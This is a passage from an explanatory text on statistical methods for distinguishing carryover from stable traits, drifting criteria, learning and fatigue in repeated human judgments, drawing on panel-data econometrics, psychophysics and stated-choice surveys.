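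We can distinguish the groups when each person answers four times. In the mixed group, the streams "no, no, yes, yes" and "no, yes, no, yes" are equally common, at 2.6% each. In the echo group, 7.4% of people give the first and 1.6% give the second.

### Four answers to the same question

The conditional logit test turns this difference into an estimate of carryover. It starts from a model in which the log-odds of a yes are

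α + γ × (last answer),

where a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. The odds are the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. The number α is the person's own tendency to say yes, which can differ from person to person in any way. The number γ measures carryover and is the same for everyone. If γ is positive, a yes makes another yes more likely.

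Call the four answers y_0, y_1, y_2 and y_3, and consider only people who said yes exactly once in the two middle places. They gave those answers either in the order no-yes or in the order yes-no. Given the first answer, the probability of no-yes followed by y_3 is

1/(1 + exp(α + γy_0)) × exp(α)/(1 + exp(α)) × exp((α + γ)y_3)/(1 + exp(α + γ)).

The probability of yes-no followed by y_3 is

exp(α + γy_0)/(1 + exp(α + γy_0)) × 1/(1 + exp(α + γ)) × exp(αy_3)/(1 + exp(α)).

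Both expressions have the same three denominators, so these cancel when we divide one by the other. In the numerators, α appears equally often and cancels too, which leaves exp(γ(y_3 − y_0)). The chance that the order was no-yes is therefore

1/(1 + exp(γ(y_0 − y_3))).

This expression does not contain α, so we can pool lenient and strict people without knowing who is who. If a person began with a no and ended with a yes, the chance of no-yes in the middle is 0.5 without carryover and 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, when γ = 1. The share is 0.5 in the mixed group, as expected without carryover, and 0.82 in the echo group, which gives γ = 1.5.

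"No, no, yes, yes" and "no, yes, no, yes" have the same number of yeses and the same first and last answers. A yes directly follows another yes only in the first stream, so carryover makes the first stream more likely. The same reasoning works for longer streams. Among those with the same first answer, last answer and number of yeses, each one's probability is proportional to exp(γ × the number of yeses that directly follow a yes).

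*Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Aguirregabiria and Carro, 2021) credits Gary Chamberlain with showing in 1985 that four answers are enough to identify γ. The method takes the first recorded answer as given, so the analyst doesn't have to explain how it came about. This is useful when the record begins partway through a person's history, because the first recorded answer then reflects both her tendencies and her earlier, unrecorded answers.

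This is consistent with the theorem that every model with a fixed trait has a twin in which all the persistence comes from past answers. The mixed group has such a twin, but in that twin each answer depends on all the earlier ones. The logit model excludes it by assuming that, of the past answers, only the last one affects the next. The urn evaluator would produce both middle orders equally often, so the test would not detect her carryover.

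### When an assumption fails

The derivation assumes one-step memory and a common γ. It also assumes that α stays constant over the four answers, that the noise in one answer is independent of the noise in the next, and that nothing changes with position in the stream. The table lists some consequences of breaking these assumptions for people whose first answer is no. The last column covers those streams that also end in no. The formula gives an even split for these streams whatever γ is, so an uneven split is a sign that an assumption has failed.

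| How the answers arise | Share of no-no-yes-yes (against no-yes-no-yes) | γ the test would report | Share of no-no-yes-no (against no-yes-no-no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tendency, no carryover | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Carryover from last answer, γ = 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Urn | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Carryover from the answer before last | 0.41 | −0.38 | 0.65 |
| Standard loosens steadily | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
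| Passing moods | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

In the row on the answer before last, the evaluator starts out equally likely to say yes or no, and each yes raises her log-odds of saying yes by 1 two questions later. This is positive carryover, but the test gives the opposite sign because in "no, yes, no, yes" the final yes repeats the answer before last.

In the loosening-standard row, no answer affects any other, but the log-odds of a yes rise by 0.5 with every question. An analyst who used only streams that run from no to yes would report a γ of 0.5. Streams that run from yes to no would give −0.5, and the last column is also wrong, so a careful analyst could catch the mistake. If there is also real carryover, α no longer cancels and the method fails.

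The moods are harder to detect. Here the evaluator says yes with probability 0.8 in a lenient mood and 0.2 in a strict one, and her mood carries over from one question to the next nine times out of ten. Her answers don't influence one another, but the test still gives a γ of 0.38. Streams that run from yes to no give the same figure, and the last column shows no problem.

Last-answer carryover, the loosening standard and the passing moods would each make a test of exchangeability fail, so a failure does not show which of them caused it. De Paula and Tamer give the same warning about state dependence, noise that is correlated over time, and people whose types change.

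The logit form matters more for measuring carryover than for detecting it. Whatever the shape of the noise, the ratio of "no, no, yes, yes" to "no, yes, no, yes" equals the person's odds of a yes after a yes divided by her odds of a yes after a no. Without carryover, that ratio is 1 for everybody. With carryover, it is the same for everybody under the logit form but not under other forms. Suppose the noise is normal, with a standard deviation of 1, and a previous yes shifts everyone by one unit. Of the two sequences, "no, no, yes, yes" then has a share of 0.84 for someone who says yes half the time after a no, but 0.89 for a strict person who says yes about 2% of the time after a no. The estimate therefore depends on who is in the pool, although its sign is still right. *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo, 2018)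 cites Chamberlain's proof that, for yes-or-no choices, this approach gives an exact answer only if the noise is logistic.

They also note that it cannot identify effects that differ from person to person. If some evaluators lean towards their last answer and others lean away from it, the pooled ratio averages the two effects and could equal 1 even though carryover affects every evaluator.

All this applies to one question asked repeatedly, but evaluators normally judge different things. An extension by Honoré and Kyriazidou (reviewed by Aguirregabiria and Carro) allows for measured influences that change over time, but it needs some cases in which those influences hardly change from one period to the next. That rules out a separate effect for each place in the stream, because the place always changes. It also rules out having every evaluator read the same sequence of different essays, because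 each essay's value then cannot be separated from the effect of its place.

Another difficulty arises when an evaluator chooses what to read next, because her answers can then affect later items as well as later answers. For example, she might turn to an easier essay after giving one a failing grade. In *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Process and Unobserved Heterogeneity*, Shin (2026) studies a model in which the next value of an observed influence depends on its last value and the person's last choice. The researcher doesn't know the rule for this dependence, and it may differ between people. The conditional method fails in this model, however long the record is. Shin proves that exact identification can fail under any other method too, unless the researcher restricts either the rule or how the process starts.

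### Fewer assumptions

An analyst who distrusts these assumptions can drop them and still put bounds on the average effect. In the example of the two groups with two answers per person, this effect is how much a yes in place of a no would change the average chance of a yes next time. Half of the people said no first, and we don't know what they would have said next if they had said yes. The share of everyone who would say yes after a yes is therefore between 34%, if none of them would, and 84%, if all of them would. By the same reasoning, the share who would say yes after a no is between 16% and 66%. The average effect therefore lies between −32 and +68 percentage points.

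That range contains the true value for both groups, 0 for the mixed group and 36 points for the echo group. For yes-or-no answers, worst-case bounds like these are always 100 points wide and always include zero, so two answers can never establish carryover without assumptions.

Much of the later research looks for a middle course. Honoré and Tamer (2006), in *Bounds on Parameters in Panel Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, assume a shape for the noise but let people differ in any way. They show that the data often don't determine one exact value for the carryover parameter, but their calculations suggest that the range of possible values is in many cases very small, so this may matter little in practice. Aguirregabiria and Carro report that, in other researchers' numerical examples, the bounds on average effects could be very wide without an assumed distribution for the noise, but shrank fast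 with longer records when the distribution was known.

*Identification of Nonlinear Dynamic Panels under Partial Stationarity* (2024) goes further and allows the noise to have an unknown distribution and depend on its own past, which would cover the passing moods. But it requires a limited form of stationarity, meaning the noise behaves the same way in different periods, and it generally yields a range instead of a single number.

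Another approach restricts how people differ. Suppose for now that there is no carryover and that there are only two types of evaluator, each with its own probability of saying yes at each place in the stream. This still allows for learning and fatigue. With T answers there are 2T + 1 unknowns, which are the two probabilities for each place and the share of people who belong to one type. The data give 2^T − 1 independent frequencies. Two answers give three frequencies for five unknowns, which is too few. Three answers give seven frequencies for seven unknowns. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2006), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, cite a proof by Hall and Zhou that three answers are enough.

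Kasahara and Shimotsu extend the idea to more types by using circumstances that vary, such as prices. Each sequence of circumstances gives further equations, provided the types respond differently enough. In a simple case, three periods are still enough if the circumstances can take at least as many values as there are types. When past choices affect present ones, their result requires six or more periods. It doesn't require a logit formula, but it does assume that people fall into a small number of types. That assumption needs justification, and it is false for evaluators whose leniency varies smoothly.

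### From γ to the size of the effect

Knowing γ exactly still leaves much uncertainty about how much carryover changes people's answers. With γ = 1, a previous yes raises the chance of another yes from 38% to 62% for someone whose α is −0.5, but only from 0.7% to 1.8% for someone whose α is −5. The average effect therefore depends on how α is distributed across people, and short records are not enough to determine the full distribution. Most econometricians had concluded that short records were not enough to determine the average effect either.

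Aguirregabiria and Carro prove otherwise. In the logit model, the average effect of a yes in place of a no on the chance that the next answer is yes equals

(exp(γ) − 1) × [P(no, yes, no) + P(yes, no, yes)],

where the two probabilities are the shares of people who give those three-answer streams. To see why, take one person, and let a be her chance of a yes after a no and b her chance of a no after a yes. Her own effect is 1 − b − a, and in a logit model this equals (exp(γ) − 1) × a × b. She gives one of the two alternating streams with probability a × b, whatever her first answer was. Averaging over people gives the formula, and at no point does anyone need to know the distribution of α.

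In the echo group, exp(γ) is 4.52 and the alternating streams make up 10.24% of the total. The formula gives 3.52 × 0.1024 = 0.36, which matches the difference between 0.68 and 0.32. Applying the formula takes only three answers per person once γ is known, but finding γ takes four.

Aguirregabiria and Carro explain the average effect through an imaginary experiment that randomly assigns firms to be in or out of a market, then compares how many in each group are active a period later. The formula predicts the result from records of firms that were not randomly assigned. For evaluators, it would predict how their next answers would differ if a coin toss forced half of them to say yes and the other half to say no. But the prediction depends on the logit model, and it would be wrong for an evaluator with passing moods. Her alternating streams are common enough that a γ of 0.38 would imply a sizeable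 effect, even though forcing her answer would not change her next one.

### What carries over to one evaluator

The results so far pool many people with short records. With a single evaluator, the sample can grow only if she keeps answering.

Her case is simpler in that she has only one α, which doesn't need to be eliminated. If the logit model holds and she answers the same question indefinitely, her share of yeses after a no and her share after a yes converge to fixed values that determine α and γ.

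The same calculation misleads when the record is short. Suppose she tosses a fair coin for each of three answers, and we calculate the share of yeses in the first two places that were immediately followed by another yes. Of the eight possible streams, six have a yes in one of those places. Their shares are 1, 1/2, 0, 0, 1 and 0, which average 5/12, or about 42%. Because this is below 50%, it suggests that she tends to reverse herself, even though the tosses are independent. Averaging the shares of a million such people would still give about 42%. Estimating each person's tendencies separately from a few answers often produces this kind of bias, which econometricians call the incidental parameters problem. To avoid it, Chamberlain's method removes α instead of estimating it.

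A long stream removes that bias, but it has to be very long. If her answers split about evenly, the standard error of the difference between her two shares is roughly 1/√n after n answers. A difference of 36 points, as in the echo group, would be clear after 100 answers. For a difference of 5 points to equal two standard errors, she would have to judge the same essay 1,600 times.

She would still have given only one answer with nothing before it. The number α describes how she answers after a no, and that no may itself affect her answer. Suppose she says yes 32% of the time after a no and 68% of the time after a yes. If only a yes affects her next answer, her chance of a yes with nothing before it is 32%. If only a no does, it is 68%. If both affect it equally in opposite directions, it is 50%. Even thousands of later answers can't show which of these is right, because each one follows another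 answer.

Separating carryover from stable preference is harder if the judge assesses a different essay each time. Each answer then adds a new unknown, the value of that essay, so the number of unknowns grows as fast as the number of answers.

The long stream must also be stationary, meaning that the same probabilities govern her answers throughout. De Paula and Tamer's results for long records depend on a condition of this kind, and they acknowledge that their set-up leaves out learning. An evaluator who answers 1,600 times will learn, tire or both. Suppose her answers never influence one another, but she says yes 20% of the time in the first half of the stream and 80% in the second, because she has come to see merits in the essay that she missed at first. Over the whole stream she says yes about 68% of the time after a yes and 32% after a no, the same rates as a member of the echo group.

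## How can carryover be told from slow drift?

The passing moods that made the conditional logit test give a wrong result are an example of slow drift. Like carryover, slow drift makes neighbouring scores similar. When an evaluator marks the same essay repeatedly, the two explanations can predict exactly the same pattern of scores.

Suppose the essay is worth 6 to her. Under carryover, her last score pulls the next one towards it:

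y_t = 6 + γ(y_{t−1} − 6) + e_t

Under drift, her score is 6 plus a mood z_t, and each mood is a faded version of the last one plus a random disturbance:

y_t = 6 + z_t, where z_t = ρz_{t−1} + e_t

Her previous mood, z_{t−1}, equals y_{t−1} − 6. Substituting this gives y_t = 6 + ρ(y_{t−1} − 6) + e_t, which is the carryover equation with ρ in place of γ. We therefore can't tell from her scores which equation is right, however many times she marks the essay.

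Yes-or-no answers raise the same difficulty, as the passing moods showed and as *Generalized Indirect Inference for Discrete Choice Models* (2015) also points out.

### The lagged-item test

Different essays can break the tie. Under carryover, her score for the essay in place t is now

y_t = u(x_t) + γ(y_{t−1} − 6) + e_t.

The last score depended on the last essay in the same way, so we can substitute for it:

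y_t = u(x_t) + γ(u(x_{t−1}) − 6) + γ²(y_{t−2} − 6) + γe_{t−1} + e_t.

Under carryover, the present score rises by γ on average for each extra point the last essay was worth. Under drift, y_t = u(x_t) + z_t, which doesn't include the last essay. We can therefore tell the two apart by comparing her scores for equally good essays that happened to follow different ones. With γ = 0.25, essays that followed an 8-point essay would score one point more on average than those that followed a 4-point essay. With drift alone, there would be no difference on average, however strong the drift.

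This works only if the quality of the essays varies independently of her mood. If the best essays are at the top of the pile and her mood worsens during the afternoon, strong essays will tend to precede generous scores without influencing them. The same could happen if she picks her next essay according to her mood.

Chamberlain (1984), in *Panel Data*, explains how much depends on this condition. He calls a relationship static if the outcome depends on the present value of some outside influence and, given that value, not on its past values. He shows that if people also have a hidden lasting trait, which may be related to the outside influence in any way, a static relationship can fit any data, so nobody can test for one without assuming a particular formula.

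A random order supplies what is missing, because it makes the essays independent of her traits and moods. The test then needs no particular formula for the drift. It doesn't even require the exact value of the last essay, since any feature that might matter will do, such as another teacher's grade for it. (In a small pile, the analyst should allow for the fact that a strong essay, once read, can't come up again.)

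A useful check is whether the next essay predicts the present score. It can't have influenced a score she gave before reading it, so a clear relationship suggests that the order depended on her state. Chamberlain similarly found that young American men's wages were related to circumstances such as union coverage in other years, including later ones. Lasting differences between the men could explain this pattern.

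Marketing researchers face a similar problem when shoppers keep buying the same brand. In *Testing for Choice Dynamics in Panel Data*, Erdem and Sun (2001) applied Chamberlain's test, which uses past values of outside influences such as price. A low price last month might affect today's choice because the shopper bought the brand then, or because she remembers the price. They concluded that the best models include both past choices and past outside influences, to separate these two effects. But including past choices creates a new problem if the errors drift.

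### Holding the last answer fixed

Suppose that only the evaluator's mood links her scores, with ρ = 0.5, and that she gave the previous essay a 7. If that essay was worth 8, she was a point too strict, and we should expect her to be half a point too strict now. If it was worth 6, we should expect her to be half a point too generous. So among essays that follow a score of 7, a better previous essay goes with a lower current score, which looks like contrast even though the previous essay had no effect on the current score.

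DeCarlo and Cross (1990), in *Sequential Effects in Magnitude Scaling*, used this reasoning to explain contradictory results from experiments in which people assign numbers to stimuli, such as noises of different loudness. In three data sets, the estimated effect of the previous stimulus was positive (0.055, 0.177 and 0.100) when the analysis left out the previous answer, but negative (−0.026, −0.111 and −0.104) when the analysis included it. These figures relate logarithms, so an effect of 0.1 means that making the previous stimulus ten times as intense raises the current answer by about 26%.

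The table shows how much one extra point in the last item's value changes the present score. Here δ is a direct pull toward the last item and κ is a direct push away from it.

| What links the scores | Effect of the last item | Effect with the last score held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Pull from last score | γ | 0 |
| Drift | 0 | −ρ |
| Pull from last item, plus drift | δ | δ − ρ |
| Pull from last score, push from last item | γ − κ | −κ |

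In all three data sets, a positive effect turns negative, which is impossible in the first two rows but possible in the other two. DeCarlo and Cross propose both a pull from the last item and correlated errors. The correlation between errors might come from attention, motivation or strategy.

The item before last could help distinguish the two explanations. It has no effect if the last item pulls the current score and the standard drifts, but it has γ times the effect of the last item if the last score pulls the current one. Earlier estimates of γ were 0.5 or less, so this would usually be a small fraction of an already small effect.

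### Carryover that the test misses

Finding no effect of the last item's quality doesn't prove that drift is responsible, because an error in that item's score can still carry over. Suppose an evaluator who marks by comparison thinks essay B is one point better than essay A, remembers giving A a 7, and gives B an 8. If A deserved only a 6, her mistake has carried over to B. But if A had been a better essay, she would have given it a higher score and seen a smaller gap between it and B. These changes cancel, so A's quality has no effect on B's score.

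If she relies only partly on the comparison, her scores follow

y_t = u(x_t) + γ(y_{t−1} − u(x_{t−1})) + e_t.

The term in brackets is how generous she was last time, which is also what z_{t−1} stands for in the drift model. The two models therefore give the same scores for any sequence of essays, and no analysis of those scores can tell them apart. An experimenter could tell them apart by making her write down a higher score for A. Her score for B would then rise if she marks by comparison, but not if only her mood drifts.

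People can judge relative to the previous trial. In *A dynamic theory of proportional judgment*, participants judged length, heaviness and roughness under instructions to use either a long-term reference point or the previous trial. For all three qualities, successive answers were more strongly correlated under the previous-trial instructions. Under a model that allowed for correlated errors, the previous stimulus had little or no effect, whereas under an earlier model it appeared to have a large contrast effect. Since the instructions changed the correlation between answers, at least some of that correlation came from how people used the previous trial. An analyst who didn't know about the instructions might have attributed it to drift.

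### Was it the item or the answer?

When the last item does have an effect, the test shows that something carried over but not what it was. A strong essay may have changed her standard directly, or the high score she gave it may have done so. These two causes are hard to separate because people usually give large answers to large stimuli. DeCarlo and Cross note that Wendell Garner recognised this problem in 1953.

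*Reactivation of previous decisions repulsively biases sensory encoding but attractively biases decision-making* reports an experiment in which 26 participants saw two coloured dots, learned from a colour cue which one to recall, and chose between two marks near its location. Neither mark was exactly where the dot had been, so the effect of the past choice could be separated from that of the past dot. Later answers shifted towards the past choice rather than the past dot. This is good evidence about memory for locations, but Bocheva (2026) describes substantial debate over whether such effects generally arise in perception, in the decision, or in both.

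### Subtracting the effect on the past

Researchers who study decisions in animals have tried to remove drift by using the fact that an answer can influence the next answer but not the previous one. Drift makes an answer resemble both, so in 2020 Lak et al. and Mendonça et al. proposed measuring how well an answer predicts the next one, then subtracting how well it predicts the one before.

In *Limitations of a proposed correction for slow drifts in decision criterion*, Gupta and Brody (2022) tested this correction on decision-makers simulated with a signal-detection model. Each simulated decision-maker receives a noisy impression of a stimulus and answers "right" if the impression exceeds a criterion and "left" otherwise. The criterion drifts from trial to trial, keeping 99.95% of its previous deviation from the baseline and adding a small random step.

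In the first simulations, past trials had no influence, but the decision-makers still seemed to repeat their answers, especially after errors. This is because errors are more common when the criterion is far from where it should be, and a criterion that far off keeps favouring the same side.

They also seemed to be influenced more by hard trials than by easy ones, as if they learned most when they were unsure. Drift should not produce an effect of the last item, but it could produce this pattern because the analysis covered only trials that followed a correct answer. A correct answer to a hard trial suggests that the criterion already favored that answer, while almost any criterion gives the correct answer to an easy one. Selecting trials by the last answer therefore undermines the lagged-item test in much the same way as holding the last answer fixed.

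The correction removed both illusions, but it can also remove real carryover, which likewise makes an answer resemble the one before it. In the echo group, where everyone repeats the first answer with probability 0.68, 68% of those whose second answer is yes also said yes first. If they answered a third time by the same rule, 68% of them would say yes again. Subtracting one figure from the other leaves zero, even though all the persistence comes from carryover.

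Gupta and Brody then simulated decision-makers who lean towards their last answer after a success ("win-stay") and away from it after a failure ("lose-switch").

| True behaviour | Behaviour after the correction |
|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-switch | Win-stay, lose-switch |
| Win-stay, no reaction to losing | Win-stay, lose-switch |
| Win-stay, lose-stay | Win-stay, lose-switch |
| Win-switch, lose-switch | Win-switch, lose-stay |

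The errors occurred even when there was no drift to correct.

A calculation shows how staying after a loss can turn into switching. Suppose a decision-maker always leans towards her last answer and her criterion doesn't drift. When the stimulus favours neither answer, she repeats her last answer 60% of the time. When the stimulus is clear, she answers correctly 90% of the time if she is leaning towards the correct answer and 80% if she is leaning towards the wrong one.

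When a clear trial follows a toss-up and she gets it right, the chance that she gave the same answer to the toss-up is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. If she gets it wrong, she was probably leaning towards the wrong answer, and the chance is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or 67%. Subtracting these from the 60% leaves an apparent 7-point tendency to stay after a success and to switch after a failure. In fact, she leans towards her last answer by the same amount after both.

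Gupta and Brody report that the International Brain Laboratory, a research collaboration, found win-stay, lose-stay behaviour in its mouse decision-making data, but win-stay, lose-switch behaviour after applying the correction. The mice may have switched after losing, but the correction would have produced that result even if they had not.

### Modelling the drift directly

Gupta and Brody's alternative is a state-space model, in which an unobserved quantity, here the drifting part of the criterion, changes over time and affects the answers. The model also includes separate effects of the last answer after successes and after failures, and the analyst estimates these effects and the drift together. A lean that persists through many answers of both kinds looks like drift, while one that reverses whenever the last answer changes looks like carryover.

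They tested the model on simulated decision-makers with a drifting criterion and win-stay, lose-stay behaviour, which the correction had got wrong. The model recovered the true behaviour with reasonable precision from as few as 1,000 trials. It also worked with different amounts of drift, as long as the random step in the criterion was no larger than the noise in perception. When the step was larger, the estimates still had the right direction but became biased and erratic.

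The two methods also gave different results for real animals. Gupta and Brody analysed data from 19 rats, with an average of about 50,000 trials each. The rats heard clicks from the left and right and earned water by turning to the side with more clicks. The correct side on one trial did not affect the correct side on the next, but the rats tended to stay after a success and switch after a failure, to varying degrees. The correction made the rats look nearly alike. The state-space model preserved the differences between them and found more switching after failures than the raw data suggested.

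Nobody knows the rats' true strategies, so the main evidence for the model comes from the simulations. These used almost the same equations as the model, so they are convincing evidence that the method works when its assumptions about drift are right, but they don't test what happens when those assumptions are badly wrong.

### Drift in people

People rarely complete 50,000 trials, so *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion* (Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues, 2025) combines data from many people. In the model, each person has their own drift and their own response to the last answer, but these values come from a distribution shared across people, so everyone's data help to estimate each person's values.

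The model also estimates how quickly drift fades. Its coefficient a, which plays the same role as ρ, is the share of the criterion's deviation that remains after one trial.

In simulations with 50 people and 500 trials each, the estimated effects of the items and other measured influences correlated above 0.98 with the true ones. The estimated path of the criterion correlated about 0.84 with the true path on average, ranging from 0.59 to 0.96 across people. Estimates of a were less reliable, correlating 0.70 with the true values, but this rose to 0.94 when each person had 5,000 trials.

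Vloeberghs and colleagues also simulated people whose criterion drifted and who had a real tendency to repeat their last answer. Their model estimated that tendency correctly. A model with a fixed criterion overestimated it and underestimated how strongly answers depended on the items. Ignoring drift can therefore make carryover look stronger and stable preference look weaker than they are.

They then applied the model to 20 real people who had each made 2,790 judgments, and estimated values of a between 0.81 and 0.96. At those rates, half of any deviation disappears within about 3 to 17 judgments. It would take nearly 1,400 judgments in Gupta and Brody's simulations, where a was 0.9995. When Vloeberghs and colleagues simulated data resembling these 20 people and fixed a at 0.9995, they recovered the criterion's path less accurately for every person.

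Drift this fast is harder to tell from carryover because both can fade within a few answers. The model also recovers the criterion's path less well when drift fades quickly and has large random steps.

Vloeberghs, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Trial-by-trial Fluctuations in Decision Criterion Shape Decision Confidence*, looked for traces of drift in people's ratings of their confidence in each choice. They used 15 data sets covering 382 people and 463,088 trials. If confidence reflects how far the evidence is from the criterion, it should rise and fall as the criterion moves. It did so in the data as a whole and in 13 of the 15 sets separately.

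Successive confidence ratings tend to be similar, which psychologists call "confidence leak". A drifting criterion could produce this without any rating influencing the next. The results make drift a plausible explanation, but they don't rule out a direct influence as well.

### Ratings with no right answer

Most of these methods come from tasks in which the experimenter knows the strength of each stimulus and which answer is correct. When an evaluator says how much she likes an essay, no answer is correct in that sense, so she has no wins or losses to react to. The analyst also doesn't know the essay's value to her. If each essay appears only once, a state-space model can't separate that value from the effect of her mood without some outside measure of the essays.

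Her stream is also likely to be much shorter. Suppose the essays' values are known and have a standard deviation of one point, as does the combined effect of everything else on her scores. After n essays, the standard error of the previous essay's effect on her score is then about 1/√n. With 30 essays it is 0.18, so only strong carryover would be detectable. She would have to mark 400 essays for an effect of 0.1 to equal two standard errors. Fourteen evaluators marking 30 essays each would provide slightly more data, but mainly about their average carryover.

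The results of a state-space model also depend on the assumed form of the drift. If her standard jumps after a coffee break, a model that assumes gradual change will spread the jump over several essays, and some of it may be counted as carryover. Conversely, if her standard follows the average of her last fifty scores, her own answers are moving it, but in a model that allows carryover only from the last answer, the movement would probably be counted as drift. Gupta and Brody recommend including these longer influences in the model when they are likely, which requires the analyst to know or guess how far back they go.

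## How can learning be told from fatigue?

Learning and fatigue both come from reading essays, whereas an evaluator's mood can drift even if she stops. Since learning and fatigue both grow with the number of essays she has judged, an essay's place in the stream can't show how much each contributes to a change in her judgments.

Suppose that each essay a grader reads helps her notice more merits, which adds 0.1 points to her later scores, but also makes her more irritable, which takes 0.1 points away. By the eleventh essay, learning has added one point and fatigue has removed one, so her scores show no trend, just as if she had neither learned nor tired. If her scores instead rise by 0.05 points per essay, learning may add 0.05 and fatigue nothing, or learning may add 0.3 and fatigue take away 0.25. Even an analyst who knew the position effect p(t) exactly could not tell how much of it came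 from learning and how much from fatigue.

The peak of a curve that rises and then falls doesn't mark the start of fatigue, although this shape seems more informative because learning usually levels off while fatigue builds up. Suppose practice adds 8 points to a rater's accuracy after the first essay, 4 after the second, 2 after the third and so on, while fatigue takes away 3 points after every essay. She is most accurate on the third essay, although she has been tiring since the first.

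Learning should also make her answers less noisy, while fatigue should make them noisier. Most researchers who study long series of choices look for this change, but it is hard to measure.

### Taste multiplied by scale

Much of the evidence comes from stated choice surveys, in which people choose repeatedly between hypothetical options, such as a cheap slow train and a fast expensive one. Analysts usually fit a logit model, in which the log-odds of choosing the first option equal

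scale × (utility of the first option − utility of the second).

Utility is how much the person values an option. Scale is the inverse of noise, so it is high when her choices follow her utilities closely and near zero when she picks almost at random.

With a scale of 1 and a utility difference of 1, a person picks the better option with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. If her choices become twice as noisy, the scale falls to 0.5 and the probability falls to 62%. The probability also falls to 62% if the noise stays the same but she cares half as much about the difference between the options, because it depends only on the product of taste and scale. Her choices alone therefore can't show whether she is tired or has become less interested.

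Options that differ in several ways make it easier to tell a change in taste from added noise. Suppose an evaluator comparing pairs of essays at first picks the one with the better argument 73% of the time when the style is equal, and the one with the better style 73% of the time when the argument is equal. If both figures later fall to 62%, noise alone could explain the change. If the figure for style falls to 50% while the figure for argument stays at 73%, noise alone can't explain it, because extra noise would have lowered both. Only disproportionate changes across attributes are evidence that tastes changed.

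For the same reason, ratios between attributes' effects are safer than the separate effects. *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue* (Bradley and Daly, 1994) analyses a Dutch survey in which each extra minute of travel lowered an option's log-odds by 0.0287 and each extra guilder of fare by 0.1484. The scale multiplies both effects, so it cancels in their ratio, which values an hour of travel time at 11.60 guilders. The paper also describes work by Swait and Louviere, who asked people to choose between options and to rate options as acceptable or not. The relative importance of the attributes was the same in both tasks, but the choices were less noisy than the ratings.

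A disproportionate change is still ambiguous. The evaluator who stops responding to style may have decided that it matters less, or she may be too tired to notice it. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, observe that people might attend only to the most important attributes while getting used to a survey, or might narrow their attention to a few attributes as it goes on. They accept that this narrowing could indicate either learning or fatigue.

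### Does noise rise or fall?

The standard evidence for fatigue is Bradley and Daly's survey, in which 243 people made 2,929 choices between train services that differed in fare, travel time, number of changes and comfort. After an easy first question, the pairs came in random order. The scale, set to 1 at the second choice, was 0.63 at the tenth, 0.37 at the twelfth and 0.24 from the fifteenth onwards. At these scales, if 73% of people would choose an option at the second question, 59% would choose it at the twelfth and 56% from the fifteenth onwards. Bradley and Daly advised against asking for more than about ten comparisons.

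They found no significant sign that tastes had changed as well, but the result is less clearly negative than they suggest. Allowing separate tastes at each place in the stream improved the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by 33 units for 45 extra parameters, which gives a p-value of about 0.02 by the usual test. That test tends to exaggerate significance, though, because it treats one person's choices as independent.

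The survey's design may account for some of the decline. Each person saw only nine train services, paired in different ways, and Hess and colleagues suggest that this repetition may have caused the fatigue or boredom. The interview also ended once the software could work out a person's full ranking, which took 10 to 16 choices. The figures for the last few choices therefore come only from people whose rankings took longest to work out, and these people may have differed from the others from the start.

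Hess and colleagues looked for the same decline in five other surveys, which they divided into nine samples. They chose surveys that randomized the question order for each person, because otherwise a run of easy questions at the start could make later answers look like the result of fatigue. The table shows eight of the samples. The last column gives the p-value for the hypothesis that only the scale changed, so a small value suggests that something else changed too.

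| Sample | Choices per person | Scale at last choice (first = 1) | p-value if only scale changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta drivers, sample 1 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Atlanta drivers, sample 2 | 8 | 1.17 | < 0.001 |
| Atlanta drivers, sample 3 | 8 | 1.23 | < 0.001 |
| British rail safety survey | 15 | 1.61 | 0.01 |
| Danish commuters | 8 | 1.21 | < 0.001 |
| Danish non-commuters | 8 | 0.61 | < 0.001 |
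| Sydney commuters | 16 | 1.34 | 0.72 |
| Sydney non-commuters | 16 | 1.09 | 0.06 |

Scale ended below its starting value in only one sample. Most of the increases could be due to chance, since only those in the second and third Atlanta samples are statistically significant. Still, the results don't support the idea that people's choices become steadily noisier over a series of 8 to 16.

The evidence that tastes changed is weaker than Hess and colleagues report. They found significant changes beyond scale in every sample except the first from Atlanta. But for the surveys with 15 or 16 choices, they used the number of extra parameters that would be right for eight choices. The table's p-values for those surveys instead use the number given by the formula in their paper. With that number, the ninth sample, from another Australian city, has a p-value of 0.36, which leaves five of the nine samples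 with clear changes beyond scale.

A fall in scale can be a sign of learning rather than fatigue, so it matters which attribute changed. Among non-commuters in the Danish samples, scale fell from 1 to 0.35 between the first choice and the second. Hess and colleagues trace the fall to the first question, where people picked the left-hand option so often that travel time had no detectable effect. Someone who always picks the left-hand option is perfectly predictable, so the estimated scale is high. When people started comparing the options, their choices became harder to predict and the scale fell.

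The tendency to pick the left-hand option also explains most of the apparent change in Danish tastes. Among commuters, sensitivity to time and cost varied from question to question about as much as expected from the changes in scale, but the preference for the left-hand option varied far more. In the British survey, sensitivity to time, cost and safety increased by different amounts, even after allowing for scale. Hess and colleagues link this to Plott's idea that people discover their preferences through experience.

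Other surveys show many different patterns. According to Hess and colleagues' review, Adamowicz and colleagues found neither learning nor fatigue over eight choices, while Phillips and colleagues found noisier answers in the second half of a twelve-choice survey. Hu found that noise fell for six choices and then rose, and Caussade and colleagues found the same pattern with the turning point at nine. Bateman, Carson and colleagues found that, over sixteen choices, answers were least reliable in the middle and most reliable at the end. Savage and Waldman (2008), in *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, found that answers got worse during online surveys but not during mail surveys.

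Some of this disagreement probably comes from the questions themselves. Day and Pinto Prades found in *Ordering anomalies in choice experiments* that answers depend on the particular order of the tasks as well as on each task's position. Unless the order is random, a trend across positions will include carryover from earlier questions.

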